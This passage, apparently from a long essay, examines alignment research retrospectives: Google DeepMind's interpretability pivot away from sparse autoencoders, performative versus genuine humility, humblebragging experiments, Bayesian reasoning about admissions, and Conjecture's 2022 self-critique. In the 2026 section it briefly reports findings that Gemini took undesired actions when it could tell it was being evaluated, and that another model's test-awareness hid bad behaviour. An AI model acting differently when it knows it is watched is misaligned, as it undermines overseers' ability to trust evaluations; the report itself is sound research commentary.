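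As they argued, Ngo withdrew "marginalist", his term for the incremental approach, and clarified that much of his criticism was aimed at other parts of the field. Shah acknowledged that he had misjudged how pessimistic Ngo was. They still disagreed about whether engineering work reliably helps without deeper understanding. The team had already conceded in an appendix that the strategy might sacrifice breakthroughs, and that its members disagreed about how much undirected research to support.

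Ngo's objection is about whether the pivot was wise, and a team can disclose everything about a failure and still choose a bad plan. But the objection also raises a question about the team's evidence. The team wants to judge ambitious interpretability by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that this favours whatever beats a simple baseline today over work that produces understanding. If so, failing such tests shows that ambitious work isn't useful yet, which its supporters might readily accept.

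### What happened in 2026

The team has mostly done what it announced. The first in its new series of research updates found that Google's model Gemini can take undesired actions in some cases where it can tell it is being evaluated, which challenges the common assumption that models behave better under those conditions. The finding complicates the lesson of the Anthropic example, in which a model's awareness of being tested had hidden bad behaviour. Another update showed that very simple AI agents can reliably find differences in behaviour between models. In the fourth, Engels and others examined whether filtering a model's training examples could remove unwanted traits.

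These projects are closer to practical safety problems than improving the reconstruction of activations was. They don't show that the pivot was right, because nobody knows what the team would have found if it had continued its old programme. Readers can more easily check whether each project met the team's own standard of solving its task better than a simple baseline.

Work on SAEs continued, even at Google DeepMind. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after announcing the pivot, the team released *Gemma Scope 2*, a large set of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 models. This fits its statement in March that SAEs would remain in its toolkit, but it might surprise anyone who had read only the headlines. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported on how to predict which SAE-style features will change a model's behaviour. In June they described a new SAE variant, and Anthropic's *Circuits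 Updates* (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool". Both reports were informal, and neither revived the hope that SAEs would uncover a model's complete set of true concepts. Astral Codex Ten's guide gives a similar account of the whole field: different teams' maps of the same model didn't match, the maps were generally no better than simpler methods for practical work, and researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would do everything.

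Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in 2026 that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to promote. In one famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took this as a sign that the network had packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

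Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes OpenAI staff who thought the work might be a major moment in the history of science, and a researcher who had noticed that people in interpretability were much calmer about it. Mowshowitz considers the work important but overhyped, and warns against treating it as a like-for-like jump in the share of neurons people can understand.

If Cammarata is even mostly right, the debate over the March experiment missed an important possibility. Marks and Nanda argued over whether to blame SAEs or interpretability in general, but both assumed that a model's activity needed some untangling. Perhaps researchers could have read most of the neurons directly, with better tools and more patience. Google DeepMind would also have one fewer reason for its pivot, since in December it listed superposition among the obstacles that made full reverse-engineering still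 seem out of reach. The team had already written that it could not rule out success for more ambitious goals with enough time and investment.

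## Performative humility, and what an admission is worth as evidence

Google DeepMind's interpretability team admitted to "significant tactical errors" and explained what they were. It had spent much of a year improving a score without knowing how much the score mattered. A post saying only that the team had made mistakes and still had a lot to learn would have sounded just as humble. But it would have been performative humility, because it would have named no error for readers to check and committed the team to nothing.

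Readers can't infer much about the rest of the post from such a sentence, because an author with a great deal to hide can write it as easily as a sincere author can.

### Humility as something people do

Many alignment researchers know the demanding standard for humility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set in two 2006 essays. In *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, he wrote that to be humble is to "take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors". He added that people who admit they are fallible and then do nothing about it are only boasting of their modesty.

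The other essay, *The Proper Use of Humility*, illustrates this with students taking a maths test. One student double-checks the answers. Another reasons that no amount of checking could bring certainty, and so doesn't check. Both accept that they might be wrong, but only the first is humble in Yudkowsky's sense. An engineer who feels sure that a machine won't fail but builds in a fail-safe anyway is also humble in this sense, though they may not feel or sound modest.

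Yudkowsky distinguishes the humility of checking one's work from social modesty, which concerns a person's status in a group. A scientist alone in space would still be wise to double-check a calculation, but would have no reason to announce that it might be wrong. Yudkowsky also thinks humility is too easy to profess, because people can answer every counterargument with "of course I could be wrong" and carry on as before.

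Researchers can meet this standard in a retrospective by naming a past error or committing to a specific change. Suppose a team writes, "We may have overestimated our method, so another lab will rerun the main test by June." The team hasn't confirmed any error, but in July readers can check whether the test was rerun.

Econlib (2008), an economics site, similarly argued that you learn less from telling yourself you're not as good as you think than from studying specific errors and no longer making them. One reader objected that overconfidence is itself a specific and common bias, so "be humble" is practical advice. That seems right for someone trying to improve, but it doesn't help the reader of a retrospective much. Most readers already know that researchers tend to be overconfident, and they need to know which claims this team was overconfident about.

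### Uncertainty, hedging and humblebrags

Three other ways of writing are easy to mistake for performative humility. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a reader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "We think there is a 30% chance that the effect would survive a larger test." | A forecast to weigh now and check later |
| Anxious hedging | "This may not be worth mentioning, and we could easily be wrong, but perhaps the method might help a little." | A sense of the author's nerves |
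| Humblebragging | "Our biggest mistake was holding ourselves to an impossibly high standard." | A compliment the author has paid to the team |
| Performative humility | "We made many mistakes and have a great deal to learn." | Nothing to check or use |

People are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. A single post can't establish that an author is calibrated, but readers can build up a record if the author gives numbers.

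Anxious hedging is harder to recognise because it uses the same phrases as honest uncertainty. Chi, an EA Forum user who was trying to use fewer qualifiers, noticed the resemblance while reading a self-help exercise that quoted a speaker apologising at length for having "just had a thought" and asked whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Chi immediately thought of an effective altruist. Chi thinks the community means to reward people for saying how sure they are, but also partly rewards nervous social signalling because the two look alike. Another user admitted to having sometimes passed off nervous signalling as honest uncertainty.

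Chi thought that one can often tell genuine and performative humility apart only by knowing the intention behind a sentence. Readers of a retrospective can instead check whether a qualifier shows how far to discount a particular claim. "We tested this on only one model" does, while "we might be wrong about all of this" applies equally to every paragraph. One reply to Chi suggested encouraging people to make bets and give numbers, but a forecaster in the same discussion warned that numbers aren't worth much without a track record or some reasoning behind them. Some hedges may not reflect what the author thinks, since Liao and colleagues found that recent GPT models add unsupported qualifications when they revise research papers.

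### Experiments on humblebragging

A humblebrag is a boast disguised as a complaint or as humility. *Humblebragging* (Sezer, Gino and Norton, 2017) reports nine studies of how common humblebrags are and whether they work. In a nationally representative sample of 646 Americans, 70% could recall hearing one. About 59% of the recalled examples were disguised as complaints ("I am so tired of being the only person my boss trusts") and the rest as humility ("I can't understand why I won employee of the month").

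The most realistic experiment took place in coffee shops near colleges. A woman who didn't know the researchers' hypothesis asked 113 students to sign a petition for a student-run food truck. Before they decided, she told some that she had got her dream internship and funding to travel to Paris. She told the others the same thing and then complained about how hard it was to choose. Of those who heard the plain boast, 85.7% signed, compared with 64.9% of those who heard the humblebrag. The difference is large, but it comes from one speaker and one pair of scripts.

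An online experiment with 403 people used a wider range of statements, mostly taken from Twitter. On scales from 1 to 7, readers rated humblebraggers an average of 3.18 for likeability and 3.93 for competence, compared with 3.79 and 4.56 for people who made the same boasts openly. Readers found the humblebraggers less sincere, and this seemed to account for nearly all of the difference. Boasts disguised as humility did better than boasts disguised as complaints, but worse than the same boasts made plainly.

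The evidence that humblebragging costs people money is weaker. When 154 students split $5 of real money with a stranger, they gave $1.05 on average to braggarts and $0.70 to humblebraggers. A larger version with hypothetical money found almost no difference.

People seem to misjudge how humblebrags are received. Sezer and colleagues asked some participants to pick the message that would win both sympathy and admiration, and half picked the humblebrag. Readers liked the person who sent it less than someone who sent a plain boast or a plain complaint.

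The experiment closest to a retrospective appears only in an earlier working paper from 2015. Sezer and colleagues asked 122 students how they would answer the interview question "What is your weakness?", and 77% named a strength in disguise, most often perfectionism. Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis scored how much they would want to hire each student. Students who named a real weakness, such as procrastination or poor organisation, averaged 3.93 out of 7, while the humblebraggers averaged 3.03. With only two raters, this result is suggestive at best. But a team writing about its mistakes faces much the same question, and it is tempting to answer with a disguised strength such as "we were too ambitious".

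According to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, Harvard placed Francesca Gino, who co-authored the humblebragging paper, on leave in June 2023 and requested the retraction of four other articles she had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors is a site where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers. On its page for the humblebragging paper, Sezer and Norton both state that Gino did not collect the data for any of the nine studies. Sezer also states that Gino did not analyse the data.

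If the results hold, obvious humblebrags in retrospectives probably do their authors more harm than good. But the experiments mostly used blatant examples, and a subtle humblebrag that readers take for a real admission may work very well. Readers who notice a problem can also still be swayed. The clinicians who read spun abstracts found the trials less rigorous but still thought more highly of the treatments.

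### Is an admission a costly signal?

Some organisations in effective altruism keep a public "mistakes" page. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has had one since it began. By 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours (a careers organisation), Giving What We Can and Animal Charity Evaluators had them too. Supporters describe these pages as a costly signal that an organisation intends to learn from its mistakes and answer for them.

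A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. In an EA Forum post, Holly Elmore defended such signals as one of the few sources of information about character. Being vegan, for example, takes planning and regular social sacrifices, which come more easily to someone who cares a lot about animals. Elmore argued that a signal can be useful evidence without being completely reliable, but did not want to defend cheap talk.

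A show of candour is strong evidence only if it is harder for someone who isn't candid, and arguments about mistakes pages often leave this out. A page may take two weeks of staff time to write, but it takes just as long for an organisation that mostly wants to look candid as for one that is, so the effort doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Offering a bet does help, because someone who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true expects to make money by betting on it at even odds, while someone who privately gives it 20% expects to lose money. A commenter on Elmore's post listed such offers among LessWrong's own virtue signals, along with the "epistemic status" notes in which writers describe their confidence at the top of a post. The notes are much weaker evidence because writing one puts no money at risk.

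What a mistakes page costs depends on what is on it. An organisation that chooses which errors to list can fill the page with minor ones. Supporters also think the signal is stronger when it comes from people of high status. As evidence of candour it is probably weaker, since an established organisation with secure funding can survive an embarrassing admission more easily than a new one can. (High-status people may still have more influence on what others do.)

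The more basic objection is that authors give up little by admitting fault where doing so earns praise. Both the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum call retrospectives "prosocial", and readers congratulated MIRI on its humility without asking what had gone wrong in its research. If authors can expect this reception, an admission may improve their reputations, and those who care most about their reputations have the most reason to make one.

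### What happens to scientists who admit they were wrong

Psychologists have studied these reputational effects since many of their field's published findings failed to replicate when other researchers repeated the studies. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another lab had tried twice to replicate a finding and failed. About half imagined that the finding was their own, and the rest that it was somebody else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or doubted the replication and stood by the result.

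The researchers averaged participants' answers to 15 questions about the scientist's reputation into a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When participants judged another scientist, the average was 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal, a modest difference. Nobody read about a scientist who made no comment, so the experiment shows that admitting error is better for a scientist's reputation than denying it, but not that it is better than saying nothing. Many participants came through Twitter and may have been unusually sympathetic to replication.

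*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) did include a baseline. It asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, and then to rate X again after each of several possible events. The table gives the change from the first rating in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

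| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without a follow-up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

So publishing their own failure raised X's perceived ability as much as being proved right did, and raised X's perceived ethics more. When somebody else failed to replicate the result, X's ratings fell, especially if X criticised the replication, but rose above the baseline if X accepted that the result might be wrong or ran a study to find out why the results differed. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, although the researchers were more forgiving of X for moving on.

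In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) found across two studies with 702 participants that researchers seemed more trustworthy and credible to the public when they criticised their own work and said they intended to reform. Stating an intention is easy, so this result supports the objection that an admission can take little effort. In *Can accepting criticism be an effective impression management strategy for public figures?*, Methner, Bruckmüller and Steffens (2020) similarly found in three experiments with fictitious politicians that people saw those who accepted criticism as warmer and more moral than those who rejected it.

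These studies leave two gaps that matter for retrospectives. The first is that participants always knew about the failure. They marked X down for dismissing a failed replication because the researchers had told them about it. In practice, an author who quietly dismisses a failed experiment usually isn't penalized, because readers never hear of it. Volunteering a hidden failure can therefore still do an author considerable harm, even if admitting one that everyone knows about may well do little.

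Good ratings also don't guarantee jobs or grants. Ebersole and colleagues asked people to compare a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. More of the researchers who responded thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical, but they expected the one with exciting results to get and keep a job more easily. A team that withdraws its most exciting result may therefore gain respect but lose funding.

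Some admissions probably also lower people's esteem for the person making them. *Ignorance can be trustworthy* proposes that when people do something harmful while seeming to know how others see it, observers judge the harm more intentional and trust them less. If so, admitting "we knew the test was flawed when we published" would lower esteem much more than admitting "we later found a flaw in the test". In all the scientists' scenarios, the original error could have been honest.

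### How much an admission should change a reader's mind

Even a cheap admission can be evidence if candid authors are more likely to make it than others are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, has a version in odds that shows how much it counts:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here, one hypothesis is that the post is candid and includes the errors and results a reader would need, even those that hurt its author. The other is that the author chose what to include mainly for its effect on their reputation. Real posts fall between the two, and the percentages below are invented for illustration.

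Suppose a reader starts with even odds that an author is candid rather than managing their reputation. If 90% of candid authors and 70% of reputation-managing authors write "we made mistakes", the likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.29. Reading that phrase raises the probability of candour from 50% to 1.29/2.29, or about 56%. If 60% of candid authors and 10% of reputation-managing authors retract a specific result, the ratio is 6, and a retraction raises the probability from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%.

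| What the reader finds | Candid authors | Reputation-managing authors | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the post is candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We made mistakes" | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| No such sentence | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| A specific retraction | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| No specific retraction | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

Given these numbers, writing "we made mistakes" hardly helps an author, but leaving it out is quite a bad sign, which may explain why the sentence is so common. A missing retraction is harder to interpret, because a team that has never published a wrong result has nothing to retract.

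The reader's starting estimate matters too. A reader who first gives a post a 20% chance of being candid would raise that to 60% after a specific retraction and to 24% after "we made mistakes".

Praise for admissions can change how much more often candid authors retract results than reputation-managing authors do. If praise led 40% of reputation-managing authors to retract something, and candid authors behaved as before, that ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and a retraction would raise the probability that an author is candid from 50% to only 60%. So the objection that admissions are easy to make is correct only if reputation-managing authors are willing to make the admission in question. Almost anyone can write "we made mistakes", but fewer people will withdraw the result that got them funded, even if they expect praise for it.

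Nobody knows the true percentages for alignment retrospectives, so the 86% is not a serious estimate. The ranking is more reliable. A retraction is also useful to readers who learn nothing about the author from it. When Redwood's team reported that its tools had sped up attacks by a factor of two, other researchers could stop relying on the earlier tenfold figure, whatever they thought of the team.

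### Why ten admissions are not ten pieces of evidence

Multiplying the ratio again for each further admission can overstate the evidence. A post might admit in general terms that the team made mistakes, was overconfident, communicated badly, moved too slowly and has a lot to learn. Five factors of 1.29 would multiply to about 3.5 and raise the probability of candour from 50% to 78%.

This would be valid only if the five sentences were independent evidence, meaning that for a given kind of author, seeing one sentence doesn't make the others more likely. But the same person wrote all five, probably in the same week, after deciding that the post should sound self-critical. After the first confession, readers should expect the rest from either kind of author. If everyone who writes one confession writes all five, the other four add no evidence, and the probability stays at 56%.

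The correct method is to ask at each step how likely the next admission is, given the ones that came before. Two independent specific retractions would have a combined ratio of 36 and bring the probability to 97%. But suppose that among authors who have already retracted one result, 80% of the candid ones and 60% of the reputation-managing ones go on to retract another. The second retraction then contributes a ratio of only 1.33, and the probability rises from 86% to 89%. (These figures are invented too.)

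An author may also admit small faults to make a larger omission less noticeable. A team could describe its poor record-keeping, its late start and a bug in its plotting code, and never mention that the main experiment failed. Each admission would be specific and true, so readers need to ask how much an error mattered as well as how precisely the author described it. In Redwood's correction, dmz cast doubt on the project's main positive result, which is better evidence of candour than a page about untidy records would have been.

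Evidence from people who had no part in writing a retrospective is better than the retrospective's own admissions. For example, a former colleague might confirm the account in the comments, or an outside team might rerun the experiment. This matters most when a post is full of severe self-criticism, as Conjecture's retrospective is.

### The case for displaying humility anyway

Performative humility can still do some good, because a general confession may make it easier for someone else to publish a specific one. In the study by Fetterman and Sassenberg, scientists who imagined a failed replication of their own work rated the harm to their reputation at 2.87, while those who judged somebody else rated it at 2.24. This gap may overstate how exaggerated the fear is, since people asked how they would judge a colleague have a reason to sound generous. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*,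 a later study, notes that some evidence suggests the worries are well-founded. But if scientists overestimate the harm, seeing colleagues admit they are fallible without suffering for it could correct them.

Modest language also makes it easier to disagree. Chi liked qualifiers that make a discussion less adversarial or show that a writer is willing to change their mind, and thought they might make the forum less frightening for people who lack confidence. A junior researcher who has spotted a wrong number in a retrospective may be more willing to point it out if the author has invited correction. But if readers attack a team for disclosing a failure, other teams may keep their own failures private.

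A strong norm of admitting errors would change the earlier calculation. Suppose it raised the share of candid authors who make a specific retraction from 60% to 90%, and the share of reputation-managing authors who do so from 10% to 40%. A retraction would then be weaker evidence of candour, raising a 50% probability to 69% instead of 86%. The absence of a retraction would be stronger evidence against candour, lowering the same 50% to 14% instead of 31%. If the two groups were equally large, the share of posts with a retraction would rise from 35% to 65%. Readers who mainly want to know what went wrong should welcome the norm, because they would learn about many more errors.

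The argument depends on displays of humility leading to disclosure, which the reputation experiments don't test. Displays could also replace disclosure, because if "we have a lot to learn" earns as much praise as a table of failed results, authors have less reason to publish the table. A commenter on Elmore's post worried more generally that virtue signalling can spiral out of control. In a community that admires confession, people might compete to sound the most self-critical. *Self-Criticism Can Be Wrong And Harmful*, a forum essay, points out that self-criticism can be inaccurate. An exaggerated confession can mislead other researchers into dropping a method that works.

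Readers have some influence over which of these happens. They can respond to a vague admission with a friendly question, such as which mistake wasted the most time. A candid author can usually answer, and asking in public gives other authors a reason to include the answer in their own posts.

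## Conjecture's eight-month retrospective: severe self-criticism as a hard case

Readers can easily discount a vague confession, but a team's statement that most of its work has failed is harder to interpret. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London start-up, to scale up alignment research, and it began work in March 2022 with five early employees. In *Conjecture*, published that November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed the company's first eight months and wrote that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The post is severe almost throughout, but some of its admissions are much more informative than others.

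### A standard that nobody met

Leahy and colleagues explained their verdict by writing that "reality does not grade on a curve". They measured Conjecture's work against p(doom), the estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and concluded that the work fell short.

Conjecture was probably right that it had made no meaningful progress on the whole problem, but almost any alignment team could have written the same in 2022. Suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of weak research teams and 90% of strong ones would have had to admit this. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.09, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the team was weak would raise that to 52%. A funder choosing between Conjecture and another group would have learned almost nothing from the admission.

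The high standard had one good effect: it kept the company from counting its output as success. Conjecture had published more than a dozen posts by then, which a softer retrospective could have presented as achievements. Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, welcomed the distinction between shipping things the company liked and making progress on alignment.

But the same standard left out a comparison that funders need when deciding which groups to support. Leahy and colleagues gave "full credit" to their epistemology team, which studied how researchers produce knowledge, for working on philosophical questions that few others had taken up. They still wrote that "comparison is irrelevant", because the work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it.

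### The admissions, project by project

| Project | What the retrospective admitted | Kind of admission |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes, a new way to analyse neural networks | Researchers could not yet use it for anything | Specific failure |
| The same project | The team spent too long polishing it | Partly flattering fault |
| *Simulators*, a post about language models | Experienced researchers did not find it helpful | Specific failure |
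| Epistemology | The work did not solve the hard part of alignment | Standard nobody met |
| Refine, an incubator for researchers | It produced no radically different research agendas | Specific failure |
| Policy on dangerous information | No other organisation publicly adopted one like it | Specific failure |
| Fundraising | Months of making research appeal to funders slowed it down | Specific failure |

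The polytope project is the best example of a useful admission. Polytopes are regions into which a network divides the space of its possible activations, and the team proposed them as a better unit of analysis than single neurons because they seemed to mix fewer unrelated meanings. But Leahy and colleagues judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something new, and nobody could say how to use polytopes to understand a network better. They called the current practical value "negligible", and another team could use both that verdict and the criterion behind it.

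*Simulators*, the company's most visible conceptual work, describes a large language model as a simulator that can produce different characters depending on the prompt. Leahy and colleagues wrote that the post was popular but that researchers who already had strong intuitions about such models got little from it. They added that months of work had led to one main output. This is a real concession, and it may even be too harsh, since one reader later called the idea the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Leahy and colleagues also wrote that this line of research had made "much slower progress than expected", but they did not say how much progress they had expected.

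The fundraising admission probably hurt the company most. Funders who read it learned that Conjecture had spent a few months shaping its research partly to impress people like them, which had made the research worse.

The post gives hardly any figures on spending, though. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, but readers can't tell how much of its money or staff time went into polytopes, *Simulators* or anything else, so it is hard for them to learn from the statement "We overinvested."

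### Faults that flatter

Leahy and colleagues admitted to polishing their work too much, which sounds like a humblebrag. But they also gave an unflattering reason, that they had not wanted to embarrass themselves, and promised to publish "imperfect, sometimes even stupid" work in future.

Other passages are harder to defend. The post opens by saying that many staff had never worked harder than in those eight months, and it ends with the lesson that "we have to optimize even harder". If a company has chosen the wrong projects, working harder on them won't help. The section on infrastructure boasts of an "impressive tech stack", comparable to those of many large industry labs, without giving figures to support the claim, and then discounts the stack as merely a means to an end.

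Leahy and colleagues followed the list of failures with a sentence that begins "The positive spin on the above" and says the organisation was much stronger than it had been in March. In a trial report, this would count as switching to another objective. The label is disarming and warns readers to expect a favourable interpretation, but it isn't evidence for that interpretation. The closest the post comes to evidence is a remark that the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Leahy and colleagues also suggested that if their reflections seemed overly critical, it was probably because they had set themselves a different standard for progress. This explanation makes the post's harshness reflect well on the company.

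The post ends with a notice that Conjecture was hiring for more than nine roles, with a deadline of 16 December. Ambitious applicants were clearly among the intended readers, and many of them would like a company that judges itself so strictly. Still, start-ups advertise jobs wherever they can, and the notice doesn't make the admissions any less true.

### Refine: none out of five

The retrospective covers Refine in one paragraph and promises a short post-mortem for the next day. The post-mortem, Adam Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), appeared on time. Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 against its target of creating researchers with their own radically different agendas. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted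 more training before working on alignment.

Shimi listed the benefits only after this. The participants had written around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. The explanations for the failure are also specific. Refine had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist sites, so it would not attract linguists or sociologists. The sessions had mostly covered two of Conjecture's own frameworks and feedback on participants' ideas, but should have started with an overview of existing research and some practice at finding flaws in it.

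The pilot missed its target, but the score doesn't show that the programme was badly designed. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would still fail about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Even that success rate would be extraordinary, since the people Shimi took as models were some of the field's best-known theorists. When a commenter asked for comparable statistics from other programmes, Shimi knew of none.

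Shimi also came to doubt the target, because training new researchers leaves the hardest questions for them to answer. Shimi thought it better to work on those questions directly, in Conjecture's epistemology team. This leans towards a pivot narrative, especially as the company had conceded a day earlier that its epistemology work had not got far either. But Shimi reported the result against the original target before questioning that target, so readers can accept the result and ignore the new plan.

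### A warm reception, with one good question

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praised the retrospective's "reflective tone and candour". He broadly agreed with its verdict and strongly supported publishing faster, because many small findings in interpretability never reached other researchers. Pace's view was more mixed. He rated the company's first months at about the 88th percentile of his expectations, but feared that selling products might be "the beginning of the end" and thought its efforts to coordinate with other labs were misguided.

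Alex Flint, another commenter, questioned the main lesson. He wrote that alignment research had historically been a "long slow slog" and that the people who made progress seemed to have stared at the problem for a long time. He asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in its two-week sprints. If Flint was right, a company with little progress after eight months needed more patience, and shorter projects would make things worse.

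None of the five comments on the Alignment Forum raised the rigour of the research.

### The critics' different diagnosis

Omega, the anonymous account behind the critique of Redwood, criticized Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023). Its contributors included an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical writer. They considered most of Conjecture's public research low in quality, and thought all of it combined would at best make a workshop paper, which is held to a much lower standard than a conference paper.

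The critics credited the retrospective with acknowledging several mistakes, including the time spent on *Simulators*, but thought it had missed the main problem, a lack of rigour. They said the posts on polytopes and *Simulators* left their assumptions and hypotheses unclear, offered little evidence, and didn't state how confident the writers were. Leahy and colleagues saw too much "legibility and polish", but the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate.

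Both descriptions could be accurate. A team can spend months improving its prose and responding to feedback without stating a testable hypothesis. Conjecture had also been trying to make its work legible to funders, who need different things from a post than researchers do. But its decision to publish rougher work sooner conflicted with the critics' remedies, which were internal peer review, stated confidence levels and theories that experiments could test. If the critics were right about the problem, the reform Nanda had applauded could have made it worse.

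The critique was not always rigorous either. It accused Conjecture of cherry-picking evidence but gave no example. One commenter complained that it described *Simulators* as ending with a claim the post never made. Another thought it unfair to hold the posts to academic standards, since Conjecture had labelled most of them as preliminary. The same commenter argued that a team looking for rare breakthroughs will have many misses. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to devote to speculation, and asked when outsiders should start to expect results.

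The best support for the critics came from a commenter who called Leahy a colleague and friend. The commenter thought only a few of Conjecture's posts, including the one on polytopes, had reached the expected quality, and that readers should demand more rigour in future. They also wrote that the core of *Simulators* predated the company and that another year of work had not made it technical enough. A friend has reason to be generous, so this is better evidence of a gap in the retrospective than the anonymous critique is.

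In an early count, the critique had 24 points from 105 votes on LessWrong and 154 points from 136 votes on the EA Forum. The critique also covered matters other than research, so the low score on LessWrong doesn't show that readers there rejected its view of the research.

### Conjecture's reply and the critics' second thoughts

The critics had shown Conjecture a draft and published its reply with the critique. Conjecture's leaders called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They said it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies they had already abandoned, and described private conversations too vaguely to answer. They believed most of it came from confidential discussions with grantmakers in August 2022, which they were willing to publish if the other participants agreed. They also thought disagreements over strategy between Conjecture and the alignment community around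 San Francisco were turning into attacks on the company's reputation. They asked the critics to rewrite the piece as a set of questions, repeated a standing offer of public debate, and proposed a questionnaire about safety plans for all AI organisations.

Much of this is reasonable, since a company can't easily rebut an accusation of cherry-picking that doesn't include an example. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post was based on public information and their own views. They removed a few details and softened the tone, but said they had no time for a public debate.

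Conjecture's leaders agreed that their research output had been weak and correctly pointed out that they had already said so publicly. But the retrospective had conceded that the research was not useful enough, while the critics were saying that it was not careful enough, so the earlier admission didn't answer their complaint. Having already admitted one fault can make criticism of a different fault look redundant.

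The critics then published a small retrospective of their own, *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*. In it, Omega reported a more hostile response than expected and admitted that the critique had made too few explicit comparisons with other groups' research, a specific fault in the part that most needed evidence. Omega also regretted not explaining why the series existed, and planned to test future drafts on typical readers because the expert reviewers had background knowledge that the commenters lacked. The less specific remarks, such as how hard it is to choose the right level of detail, are less useful.

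### Which promises the company kept

Conjecture did start publishing faster. Its own list of articles has 14 posts from before the retrospective and 17 from the three months after it. Some of the later posts were as rough as promised, including one presented as a loose collection of "thoughts and confusions". Another, from December 2022, was an interim report on sparse autoencoders, the method that Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving. On artificial data, a very simple autoencoder had recovered the features that the researchers had built in. According to a commenter on the 2023 critique, this work and another short Conjecture project led several independent researchers to change direction. This supports the decision to publish early, despite the method's later troubles.

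The burst was short. The list has only six posts from the rest of 2023, and two of those are policy proposals and one is a staff opinion survey. (The list is incomplete in places, and the company's policy on dangerous information may have kept other work private.)

Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription tool, in early 2023 and was promoting another product, Tactics, in December 2024. It had promised in the retrospective that product work would not take resources from research. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products by mid-2023, which makes that promise doubtful, though those staff may have been new hires.

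It is harder to judge whether Conjecture kept its promise of a unifying research agenda. Leahy and colleagues said they were drafting a post on how interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools fitted together, but the list includes no such post. In February 2023, Conjecture instead announced cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps so that people can predict their limits. This was a single agenda, but not the one the retrospective had described. The critics reported that many of the interpretability researchers left after the change.

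In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) traced the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer 2022, a few months before the retrospective. The ideas may have been too tentative to mention, but someone who applied for an interpretability job in December 2022 would have wanted to know about them.

Leahy also dropped the severe standard in the anniversary post. He wrote that most things the company had tried had not worked, "but that's the process of learning", and that after "many months of dead ends" it had found something. It was now working on control, meaning AI systems that do exactly what people tell them to, which he considered much easier than alignment as a whole. He wrote that the company's systems could carry out basic steps of reasoning with "perfect accuracy", but gave no test results. The post is close to a pure pivot narrative, and readers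 learn much less from it about what failed than from the 2022 post. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end.

### Candid or performative?

The argument that the 2022 retrospective was candid rests on admissions that could have hurt the company. Leahy and colleagues played down their most visible post, described a major interpretability project as practically useless so far, and told funders that courting them had damaged the research. Refine's score of 0 out of 5 followed a day later. Even critics who thought poorly of Conjecture's research credited the company for several of these disclosures.

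The opposing case starts from the harshest sentence in the post, which would have applied to nearly every other alignment team. The post listed caring too much about quality among the faults, gave trying harder as the main lesson, and didn't mention a lack of rigour, the weakness outsiders later criticised most. Readers who have just seen a company condemn most of its own work are unlikely to suspect that it has left something out.

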